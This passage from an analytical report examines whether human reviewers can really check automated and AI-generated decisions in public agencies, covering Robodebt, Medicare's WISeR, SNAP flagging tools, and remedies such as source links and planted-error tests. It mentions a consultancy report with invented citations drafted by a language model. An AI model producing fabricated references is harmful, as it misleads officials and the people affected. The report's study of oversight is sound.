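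Robert Charette reported fuller totals in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The computer alone had made 40,195 of the original fraud findings, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong.

The 44% figure is more relevant to human review because somebody at the agency had handled those cases, and it shows that a person's involvement did not make a finding reliable. Staff had not necessarily caught about half the errors, since the software may have sent them different kinds of cases, and "some part" could mean a full investigation or a few keystrokes.

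These figures are more useful than most evidence from scandals because the agency reviewed tens of thousands of findings, not just those people had complained about. They are real error rates, though only for one badly designed system. The errors were probably not especially hard to find, since ordinary staff found them once someone told them to look. By then the state had pursued many people for money they did not owe, and in 2022 it paid $20 million to settle a class action.

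### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a similar mistake with income on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", as the financial regulator APRA explains in its summary of the official inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

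Averaging divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights for which welfare recipients reported their earnings. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings from January to June while she received benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The software would therefore show A$13,000 in unreported earnings while she was on benefits, and a debt for some of those benefits. The division is correct, so only the dates on her payslips would reveal the error.

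The department had compared recipients' reports with tax records for years before Robodebt. A mismatch then gave staff a reason to review the file, and they might ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, a mismatch led to an automated notice, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. It had previously handled roughly that many cases in a year.

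The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, found that the automation had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* also quotes the commission calling the system "extremely rigid". As in Michigan, this was mainly a case of absent review, because the department had saved money by removing the step in which a person looked for the payslips.

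Some staff still handled Robodebt cases but lacked the authority to correct errors they could see. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that the new process kept staff from fixing errors such as income that the system had counted twice because an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. She warned the head of the department in early 2017, but the scheme continued until November 2019.

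Restoring the old checks would not have fixed everything. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging, but an official who checked each debt against the department's own formula would have found the sum correct and approved it. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government held former ministers ultimately responsible, but also blamed failures in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

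The commission wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An expert could have spotted Robodebt's flaw in one line of arithmetic, but publication would help less with an AI summary because a language model has no such rules to publish.

### Dutch officials who did not know why

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model from 2013 onward to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

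The model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official who knew that a mother's nationality had raised her score could have objected or at least discounted the score, but one who knew only that the file was high-risk had no way to question it. That official might even have taken the rating as a reason to keep looking until she found something wrong, and most families' paperwork has a gap somewhere.

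Officials' response to such a gap made the harm much worse. The tax authority believed the law required it to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall, such as a missing contribution to the childcare fees, and the highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019. An official who could see that a family was honest therefore had little room to be lenient. These reviewers lacked information and authority, and more time would not have given them either.

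The model was only one cause of the scandal. A fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency under suspicion, and people had chosen those targets. Readers cannot tell from reports on the scandal how many families would have kept their benefits if officials had known the reasons for the scores.

A language model could give a reason for every flag, but those reasons might have made Dutch officials even less likely to question the score, given Rystrøm and colleagues' warning about generated explanations.

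### Who says no in Medicare

All three of these schemes used fixed rules or risk scores. A newer American programme, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65, will pay for a treatment. It began in six states in January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has hired one private company for each state to review 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators.

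Doctors can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays, according to a May decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor (GAO, 2026). If the company refuses a request, Medicare will deny the claim.

Software can approve a WISeR request by itself, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. In *WISeR Model*, Virtix Health promises that a board-certified physician does this in Washington State. In Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, the head of Humata Health, another contractor, said the company's computers could never refuse a request.

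Letting software approve the easy cases while clinicians review refusals is sensible. A wrongful refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money, although unnecessary procedures also carry medical risks. This arrangement should give clinicians more time for each refusal, but that depends on how many clinicians the company hires.

### What the WISeR records contain

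Much of what outsiders know about WISeR comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the programme in its current form. EFF released more than 800 further pages of records on 27 October 2026, according to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). These records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March.

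Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes CMS's letters to the contractors. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters on advance requests. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns". Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

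Genzeon took full responsibility and replied that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The release contains no written replies from the other two.

These letters are good evidence of a chaotic launch but weak evidence about human review, because a clinician may have read a patient's notes carefully before the computer failed to send the letter. A blank letter is still a serious problem. The patient's doctor is the person most likely to notice that the reviewer missed something, and a blank letter gives the doctor no stated reason to dispute.

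The reviewers probably had a heavy workload. In *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), a set of slides for Ohio doctors by Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association, Innovaccer reports "substantially more volume than we projected." It says it expanded and trained its team of peer reviewers in the first half of the year and tuned its AI to find specific information across patients' charts. If clinicians rely on what the AI finds, they risk missing what it omits, as an asylum official reading a summary does. But the contractors have disclosed little about their systems, so it is unclear how much generated text the clinicians see.

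According to EFF's account of an earlier batch of records, from September, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. High refusal rates don't prove that the decisions were bad, because CMS chose these treatments in the belief that doctors often overuse them. EFF's account has no figures on how often clinicians overruled the software or how long they spent on each case.

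In its comments on the programme, the American Hospital Association argued that medical review of AI recommendations is often little more than a "check-the-box exercise". It asked CMS to track the time spent on each refusal the AI proposed and the number that physicians overturned. In a June letter, members of Congress requested a long list of other data, including approval and appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

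Without such data, nobody outside the WISeR programme can tell whether its clinicians are rubber-stamping. Nominal review is a real danger there, but the records do not establish that it has happened.

### Why the contractors' pay matters

The danger comes partly from how CMS pays for reviews. According to GAO, CMS reimburses the companies that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews. WISeR contractors instead receive a share of the spending they avert, so they earn money only from refusals.

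CMS argues that several safeguards offset this. It audits decisions, lowers the pay of contractors with poor quality scores, and can remove a company that is often wrong. A contractor receives nothing for a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal, and must process repeat requests at its own expense.

The pay cut is small, however. EFF found in the programme's data guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose that every refusal earns the same amount. A contractor makes V sound refusals and W wrongful ones that nobody overturns, and the wrongful ones cost it a share q of its pay. It then earns more than it would have from the sound refusals alone if:

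W > V × q ÷ (1 − q)

With 1,000 sound refusals and a 10% cut, the contractor comes out ahead once it has made about 111 wrongful refusals. With a 5% cut, it needs only about 53. The formula leaves out the cost of repeat requests and the threat of removal, which may well deter a company more than the cut does.

Appeals may also catch fewer errors than CMS implies. A patient appeals against a denied claim, and there is normally no claim until she has had the treatment, so if she gives up after the first refusal, she has nothing to appeal. Her doctor can submit the request again or ask to discuss it with a reviewer, but both take time that a busy practice may not have.

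The incentive applies to the company, and the clinicians who review refusals have their own professional duties. But the company decides how many clinicians to employ and how many cases each must finish in a day, so it could make careful review impossible even if they have full authority to overrule the AI.

CMS had not answered Hanson's questions about the letters when the article came out. The agency's published position is that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes that this position predates the October release. CMS could support its position with its own audits if it recorded the software's proposal and the clinician's decision as well as the auditor's conclusion.

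Hospitals have reported harm from delays. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete. Hanson also notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In July, the Senate declined to take up a resolution to repeal the programme, which remains in operation.

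### Rulings and reports that a model drafted

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals would test more directly whether officials can review generated text quickly. In 2024 the state's employment department hired Google to build a system that would read hearing transcripts and draft rulings, each of which a human referee would check before issuing. That September, Todd Feathers reported in Gizmodo that officials hoped to cut the time for writing a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases.

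A referee could read a ruling of about 1,200 words in five minutes, but not the transcript of an hour's hearing, so she would have to check the draft against her memory, like a social worker reviewing an AI note. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Feathers that the state would save that much time only if the review was cursory.

The five-minute figure was a hope expressed before the launch, not a measurement of referees at work. Still, an error in these rulings would be unusually hard to correct. Another lawyer at Nevada Legal Services explained that a court hearing a further appeal cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If a model invented a fact and the referee signed the ruling, the claimant might be unable to get it corrected on appeal.

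Public auditors have begun to examine generative AI, but they have mostly looked at what agencies use and how they govern it. In a July 2025 report, the GAO found that uses of generative AI at selected federal agencies had risen about ninefold in a year, and described the challenges officials faced. The Australian National Audit Office examined how the country's tax office governs its AI systems. Neither auditor planted errors in generated text to see whether staff would find them.

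The clearest recent failure to check generated text in government involved a report that the Australian employment department published in 2025. The report, by the consulting firm Deloitte, covered automated welfare penalties, the same general subject as Robodebt. It cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The errors came to light by accident. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of its fee, the Associated Press reported that October.

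Staff at both the firm and the department had the chance to check the references, and none of them faced a caseload of benefit claims. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the report came out. He first noticed a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a law professor at his own university and on a subject outside her field.

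## Reports on staffing and time for review

Staffing reports cover vacancies, caseloads and budgets, which give only a rough estimate of the time an official has for each case, including any checking of AI output. In 2025 and 2026, American and New Zealand agencies adopted AI while they were losing staff, taking on new work, or both.

### Why American states want fewer payment errors

The pressure is easiest to see in SNAP, the American food benefits programme. The federal government used to pay for all the benefits, but under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, states with high payment error rates must pay part of the cost from October 2027. The error rate is the share of benefit money that a state pays above or below the correct amount, mostly by mistake. GBH's *Understaffed DTA faces steep SNAP penalty risks* (2025) reports that a state must pay 5% of benefits if its rate is between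 6% and 8%, 10% if between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that.

Most states are over the threshold. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports a national error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 and cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to pay. The law also raised the states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75% in October 2026, which made caseworkers more expensive for states to employ just as accuracy became more valuable.

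The main SNAP error rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly refuses, as States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) points out. If a caseworker doubts a family's stated income and wrongly approves the claim, the overpayment counts against the state, but wrongly refusing it would not change the rate. A short-staffed state therefore has a financial reason to check approvals more carefully than refusals.

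The Urban Institute and APHSA, an association of human services agencies, surveyed all 50 state SNAP agencies in May and June 2026, and 39 replied. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2026) reports that 32 were "implementing or considering using AI or automation" to reduce errors, and 16 were already introducing tools that flag high-risk cases. The figure of 32 overstates how many states rely on AI because it also includes states using ordinary automation and states only considering either technology. Agencies answered the survey, not caseworkers, so it is better evidence of managers' plans than of how staff check AI output.

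### What a caseworker does with a flag

In asylum work an official checks what the software wrote, whereas the SNAP tools check the caseworker's case, and she then has to decide whether each flag is right. If a family reports earning $1,200 a month but a payslip shows $1,400, for example, the caseworker has to open the payslip, see whether the extra $200 was one-off overtime, perhaps phone the family, and then correct the case or dismiss the flag.

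Checking a flagged case is easier for a reviewer than finding an omission in a summary, because she knows where to look. But she may assume that a case without a flag is sound. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, many medical students made this mistake with unsafe prescriptions when faulty software gave no warning.

Michigan's tool reads cases before staff approve them. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that it had done 17,500 reads in three months, far more than staff could do by hand. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tool had caught more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors" in about 1,500 reads, or roughly $100 per read. These figures do not show how many of the potential errors were real or how long staff took to check them.

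The state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case, according to Blake. Its spokesperson said the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. In July, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan requested the department's procedures for reviewing flags, its staff training, and any record of whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output (ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026)). Access to the reasoning makes a big difference to the workload, because a caseworker who sees only that something is wrong must recheck the whole file, as Dutch officials had to when they received high risk scores without reasons.

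Nevada uses a tool from the software company SAS that scores cases for risk each month. Staff can start with the cases most likely to contain an error and those with the most money at stake, then work down the list as time allows. SAS says caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. It gives no figure for underpayments, although these also count as errors and a family that receives too little needs the correction more.

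Federal rules give states little guidance on staffing. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states to get approval before they use AI to flag cases. States must also explain how the AI will affect staff duties and how they will monitor its accuracy. The memo sets no minimum time for reviewing a flag.

### How much time a caseload leaves

In Massachusetts, the average SNAP caseworker had about 1,300 cases in late 2025, compared with between 800 and 900 before 2020. GBH takes these figures from a report by the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute, which campaigns for more caseworkers. A caseworker who works 1,700 hours a year has about 78 minutes a year for each of 1,300 cases, down from two hours with 850 cases. That time has to cover interviews, documents and phone calls as well as any checking of AI output.

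Whether flags fit into this time depends mostly on how many there are:

hours spent on flags = reviews × share flagged × minutes per flag ÷ 60

Suppose a caseworker reviews each of her 1,300 cases twice a year and a flag takes 20 minutes to resolve. If the tool flags 10% of reviews, she needs about 87 hours a year to resolve them, or 5% of her working time. If it flags 40%, she needs about 347 hours, or 20%. The agency can reduce flags by making the tool less sensitive, but the tool will then miss more errors. The flag rates and the 20 minutes are hypothetical, but a state could measure both in a short pilot before buying the tool.

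Falling caseloads do not necessarily give staff more time. The Nevada Independent's *Despite low error rate, Nevada may still need to pay millions* (2026) reports that the number of people on SNAP in the state fell by about 15% between July 2025 and March 2026. But Nevada had also begun to review eligibility twice a year instead of once. If that applied to every case and staff numbers stayed the same, each caseworker would do about 70% more reviews. Interviews also take longer now because caseworkers have to explain new work requirements.

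Staff numbers may fall. The head of Nevada's agency told legislators in August 2025 that it might leave posts vacant to pay for the new rules. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year* (2026) quotes state senate majority leader Nicole Cannizzaro, who objected that staff would have to do more while "we are going to leave vacancies open". Nevada's error rate was 6.22% in fiscal year 2025, just over the threshold. Officials expect that a penalty of about $44 million a year would lead to hiring freezes or job cuts, which could leave fewer people to catch later errors.

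Hiring may be cheaper than paying the penalty. The Law Reform Institute estimated that 200 more caseworkers would cost Massachusetts about $30 million, presumably per year, while a penalty at the 10% level would cost about $250 million a year. Hiring would pay for itself if it had a 12% chance of avoiding the penalty. Nobody has shown that hiring would avoid it. However, U.S. Digital Response's *How states can improve SNAP payment accuracy*, based on research with Arizona, North Carolina and Maryland, also attributes errors partly to staff having too many cases and too little time. The New Bedford Light's *New error rate puts Massachusetts SNAP program at risk* reports that Massachusetts legislators instead sent the governor a budget with nearly $21 million less for caseworkers, which a local think tank said could mean about 150 layoffs.

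Caseworkers are also getting tools that write text. Government Executive (2026) describes one that answers SNAP policy questions in plain language, cites sources, suggests next steps, and leaves the decision to the caseworker. Any time the caseworker spends opening those sources has to fit within the same 78 minutes.

### Veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decides which former service members qualify for disability payments. In July 2026, its officials assured Congress that AI would not replace the people who process claims, as Robles (2026) reports in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Democrats worried about staffing levels, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said some VA employees had reported getting incorrect information from the claims processing technologies.

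These complaints are evidence that the tools make errors and that employees catch some of them. But Budzinski was passing on what others had said, and complaints cannot show how many errors went unnoticed.

The officials' assurance also doesn't cover how many claims each person has to finish. Suppose a processor's target is eight claims in an eight-hour day, or one an hour. If each medical file takes two hours to read, she would still make the decisions, but she could meet the target only by relying on someone else's account of the files.

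The department appears to be hurrying. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes the case of Paul Rushing, an Army veteran whose denial letter mentioned medical issues unrelated to his own and relied on a medical opinion that, he says, his doctor never gave. Rushing blamed "copy-paste errors" from another veteran's letter, which people can make without AI. Someone who compared the letter with his file should have noticed the errors, so the case suggests that the final check was weak, however the text was produced.

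Katz also reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which veterans ask for a second look before they go to an appeals board, has doubled since President Trump took office. This may mean that the department is making more wrong decisions, but it could also be issuing more decisions of the same quality or taking longer over the reviews.

The best-known staffing figure covers mostly health workers, which makes it less relevant to claims processing. A Democratic report in January 2026 found that the VA had lost 40,000 employees in a year (Katz, 2026, *VA has shed 40,000 employees, Democratic report finds*). Of those, 88% had worked in the department's health service (Kime, 2026, *VA leader's policies delaying care, destroying work force, report says*). That leaves about 4,800 from the rest of the department, only some of whom would have processed claims.

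### New Zealand's benefits ministry

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development pays benefits and pensions. The country's largest trade union, the Public Service Association, claims that the ministry has lost hundreds of staff and no longer has the resources to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the union says that staff have "less time, less support and more cases than ever before" and expects the ministry to use more AI.

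The union has an interest in opposing job cuts, and it gives no figure for cases per worker to compare with the ministry's records. Its main example also involves work done by people rather than AI. After Parliament rushed through a change in the law, the ministry wrongly suspended some people's payments, which the union blames partly on too few staff handling too much paperwork. If the union is right, the same staff would probably struggle to check automated decisions too, but the example does not show that they have failed to do so.

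### An official who called human review "untenable"

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that his agency could not afford to keep a human in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. He was talking about AI agents that do IT and security work, not about SNAP, the food benefits program that the USDA also oversees. State agencies, not his office, decide who gets SNAP.

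His conditions were that the agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop. The other officials Will quotes mostly discussed governance or their own projects rather than Rojas's point.

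Continuous monitoring is a more plausible substitute for a person in security work than in casework. An agent opening a file without permission can be detected from a network log, but no log can reveal that an asylum summary has left out the claimant's visit to the police.

### Where the saved time goes

If AI saves officials time, their agency can let them spend it on checking its output or give them more cases. A State Department official told the October conference that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, and the Home Office estimated that its pilot saved 23 minutes per asylum case. Neither figure shows what staff did with the time.

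Some agencies seem willing to spend more time on accuracy. In the APHSA survey, 14 states said they had hired more quality assurance staff or were considering it, and 15 had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time, so some families may be waiting longer for a more careful decision. Nevada's supervisors now review cases before approval rather than afterwards, but the state's new software did not free up the time for this. The change was part of an overhaul that began in June 2025, and the software was not in use until the following spring. Dumfries and Galloway is still the clearest example of an agency deliberately protecting the time saved, though the evidence is the social work director's own account.

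There is about as much evidence that other work will take up the time, and it is no stronger. In the same survey, 16 states named a hiring freeze or reduced hiring as a possible result of having to share benefit costs. Allison Buffett, a health policy analyst, told Axios that stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks are coming, and that states are giving some of this time-consuming work to AI rather than staff (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). If so, AI might only stop the workload from growing, and caseworkers would have no spare time to divide between checking and new cases.

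Most of this evidence is testimony, plans or forecasts. Researchers could add to it by surveying frontline staff about how many minutes they spend checking an output and how often they skip checking the source. The survey that the Roosevelt Institute cites is about workload in general.

The most detailed description of overloaded reviewers comes from outside government. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington, held a panel discussion with people from industry and wrote about it in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*. They estimate that the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed those shares. They write that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

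The shares of time spent on drafting and review can reverse even if each document takes no longer to review. Suppose a report once took eight hours to draft and two to review. If AI cuts drafting to half an hour and review still takes two hours, review goes from 20% of the total time to 80%. The reviewer's workload can still grow, because the drafter can now produce 16 reports in the eight hours that one used to take, and those 16 need 32 hours of review.

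## Ways to keep review working, and how far they have been tested

An agency with overloaded reviewers can make each check quicker, give them more time, or have them fully check only some outputs. It also has to measure whether the change helps. Most experiments on making checks easier used patients, online volunteers or professionals from other fields. The two ways of measuring review, planted errors and quality assurance samples, have closer precedents in government.

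| Remedy | Closest evidence from officials' work | Tests on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the source | The Home Office's policy search gives references, effect unmeasured | Patients, online volunteers |
| Own judgement first | Two American counties do this, with no comparison group | Experiments with algorithmic advice |
| Warnings and confidence scores | None identified | HR and banking professionals, online volunteers, three clinicians |
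| Protected time and caseload limits | Dumfries and Galloway protects time, effect on errors unmeasured | Small experiments on time pressure |
| Full review of selected cases | Nevada ranks benefit cases by risk, with no published comparison | None identified |
| Planted errors | Test calls to US tax helpline staff | Nonprofit caseworkers, physicians, medical students |
| Independent samples | Routine practice in several agencies | Not needed |

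### Links from the text to its source

The most encouraging result comes from a small study of patients. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, had GPT-4 summarise medical notes, split each summary into claims and match each claim to a passage in the note. Moving the cursor over a claim highlights the matching passage in the note alongside. Twenty people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. With the links, they got 70% right and took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without them.

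Officials have a harder task than the readers in this study. The notes were about 300 words long, and each question pointed readers towards the part of the summary that was wrong. An asylum official with 50 pages to check gets no such guidance. The errors were contradictions and unsupported additions, so the study does not show whether links help people find omissions. Readers also felt about as confident without the links as with them, which is a reason to distrust officials' own sense of how well they check.

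The links can be wrong. Clinical specialists judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 incorrect. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a stricter form of linking, in which the model supports each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim. The paper tested language models on clinical questions using automated checks, with no human readers.

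Links do not show what a summary left out. Kambhamettu and colleagues partly address this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage the summary used, so that they can read the rest. The claimant's visit to the police would be in the unhighlighted part of the transcript, along with most of the other 50 pages, so finding it could still take a lot of reading.

Source links also help only the people who open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested 308 American adults on hard factual questions with help from an AI that gave wrong answers half the time. Adding links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source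 and 24.2% if they did not. They also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people click more.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) similarly reports that when an answer had a single citation, 24 participants checked it and 72 did not. Highlighting the source passage on the same screen, as in *Traceable Text*, at least saves the reader from opening another document.

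### Recording a judgement first

An official who writes down her own view before seeing the AI's output has something to compare it with. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they were first prompted to decide for themselves. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in which wrong AI advice did less damage when people saw it after making their own judgement.

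Reviewers who see a tool's advice only after discussing a case may disregard it even when it is good. In Douglas County, child welfare teams saw the risk score only after an initial discussion, and it changed almost none of their decisions.

How long it takes an official to form an independent view of a case before reading an AI summary depends on whether she was at the interview. If she was not, she must read the transcript, which takes most of the time the tool was meant to save. A social worker who made the home visit could spend two or three minutes listing the facts she thinks matter most before she opens the AI's note, then check the note against her list for omissions. This would be easy to try, but none of these studies tested it on generated notes.

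### Warnings and confidence scores

A general warning takes almost no effort to add, but the one in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop a discriminatory AI from shifting professionals' choices.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall, so they were presumably less accurate when it was right. In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Officials who look things up may likewise become more confident in an answer without finding the mistake in it.

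Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies show staff how confident the system is and explain what the confidence levels mean. A score of 90% is useful for a single answer if answers with that score are right about nine times in ten. A single score for a page of prose does not show which sentence is doubtful. Scoring each sentence would not flag the missing police visit, because there is no sentence about it to score. None of the trials with caseworkers varied a confidence score.

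Specific flags look more promising for catching omissions. *CARE* (2026) describes software that marks sentences in a medical record that the summary may have missed. In a small test, the share of known omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the higher figure includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician noticed the flag. The share that clinicians found themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study had only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, and did not log whether they accepted each flag.

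A good flag is less useful if acting on it takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Green suggests studying rules that make staff justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. The experiment and the evidence from the Polish job centres both suggest that such rules would discourage corrections. An agency that wants reasons on record could ask for them in a random selection of cases, whether the official accepted the output or changed it, so that accepting it is not always the easier choice.

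### Protected time and caseload limits

Giving reviewers more time is the most obvious remedy for hurried checking, but it is also one of the least tested. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that staff numbers and review time should grow with caseloads and the number of automated decisions, and that agencies should not reward staff for speed. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they cannot review decisions promptly. This would spare people from waiting, although the agency would pay for some ineligible claims.

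The experiments on time pressure give only weak evidence that hurried people miss more errors. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* found automation bias about 7% of the time, which may have been too few cases to show whether time pressure made it more common.

In a study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, medical experts typically needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate a 150-word summary of a 300-word note. That time included checking the links and proposing corrections, so officials might be faster, but they also work from far longer sources.

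If an agency limits each official to six cases a day instead of eight, it needs a third more officials to decide the same number. Before paying for them, it could try the lower limit with randomly chosen teams for three months, plant the same errors in every team's summaries, and compare how many errors are caught by teams with and without the lower limit. None of the studies here has run such a trial.

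### Full review for selected cases

An agency that cannot check every output can concentrate on the riskiest ones. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, built such a system for instructions that tell patients how to take their medicine. Software scores each text for readability, similarity to the source and factual consistency. Texts that score poorly, or that contain safety-critical content, go to a person who must approve them before release. Supervisors monitor the overall pattern and adjust the thresholds. The paper reports no user study, so the system's effect on errors is unknown.

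The invented agency from the earlier arithmetic has 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and its full checks take 20 minutes each and catch 90% of errors. If the software selects 200 drafts that contain 30 of the errors, officials will catch 27 in about 67 hours. If they check 200 drafts at random, they will catch about nine in the same time. Checking all 1,000 would catch 45 but take 333 hours.

The other 800 drafts still contain 20 errors, and the agency will not know this unless it also checks some of them at random. The filter is probably worst at catching omissions. Jerry and colleagues' software can detect a missing safety warning because it compares the text with structured medication data, but an asylum interview comes with no comparable list of facts that the draft must include.

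### Planted errors

Mixing known mistakes into officials' normal work can show whether any of the other remedies raises the detection rate, though it does not itself make checking easier.

Suppose officials catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The agency could reject a claim that review catches three quarters of errors like these, but it could not conclude that this office is worse than one that caught 26 of 50, because their intervals overlap heavily. It would need to plant about 97 errors before a change and another 97 afterwards to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60%. If the 50 errors went to only five officials, the uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests, because one careless person could account for much of the result.

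Planted errors can be easier to notice than real ones, because people tend to invent obvious mistakes while a model's mistakes usually fit the rest of the text. Real errors may also cluster in long, confusing files, and slant is hard to plant at all. Officials who know about the exercise may read more carefully while it lasts, and they will learn to expect errors if too many are planted. An agency that plants one error in every 20 summaries needs 1,000 summaries to place 50 errors, so a realistic test takes time. The agency can make the errors more natural by copying mistakes, including omissions, that specialists have found in earlier outputs and putting them in similar files.

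Planting errors in live cases also puts claimants at risk. If an official misses one, somebody has to correct the text before she decides the case. Closed cases avoid this risk, but officials will probably recognise them as a test.

The nearest precedent is the telephone helpline of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Congress's auditors began testing the accuracy of the helpline's answers in 1978, using their own tax questions. The IRS agreed that the questions were reasonable but disputed the survey's design and methods. The auditors replied that nobody knew what a representative set of questions would be. In 1988 the IRS developed its own programme of test calls to reflect taxpayers' real questions better, and the auditors later found it reliable. Those calls tested whether staff gave correct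 answers, not whether they caught a machine's mistakes, but an agency that plants errors should expect the same argument about whether they are typical. It would do well to agree the mix of errors with frontline staff before anyone sees the results.

### Independent quality assurance samples

A quality assurance sample is a set of finished cases that specialist staff check a second time. If the agency draws it at random, it can estimate how many errors there are without planting any. The number of cases it needs for 95% confidence is:

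n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

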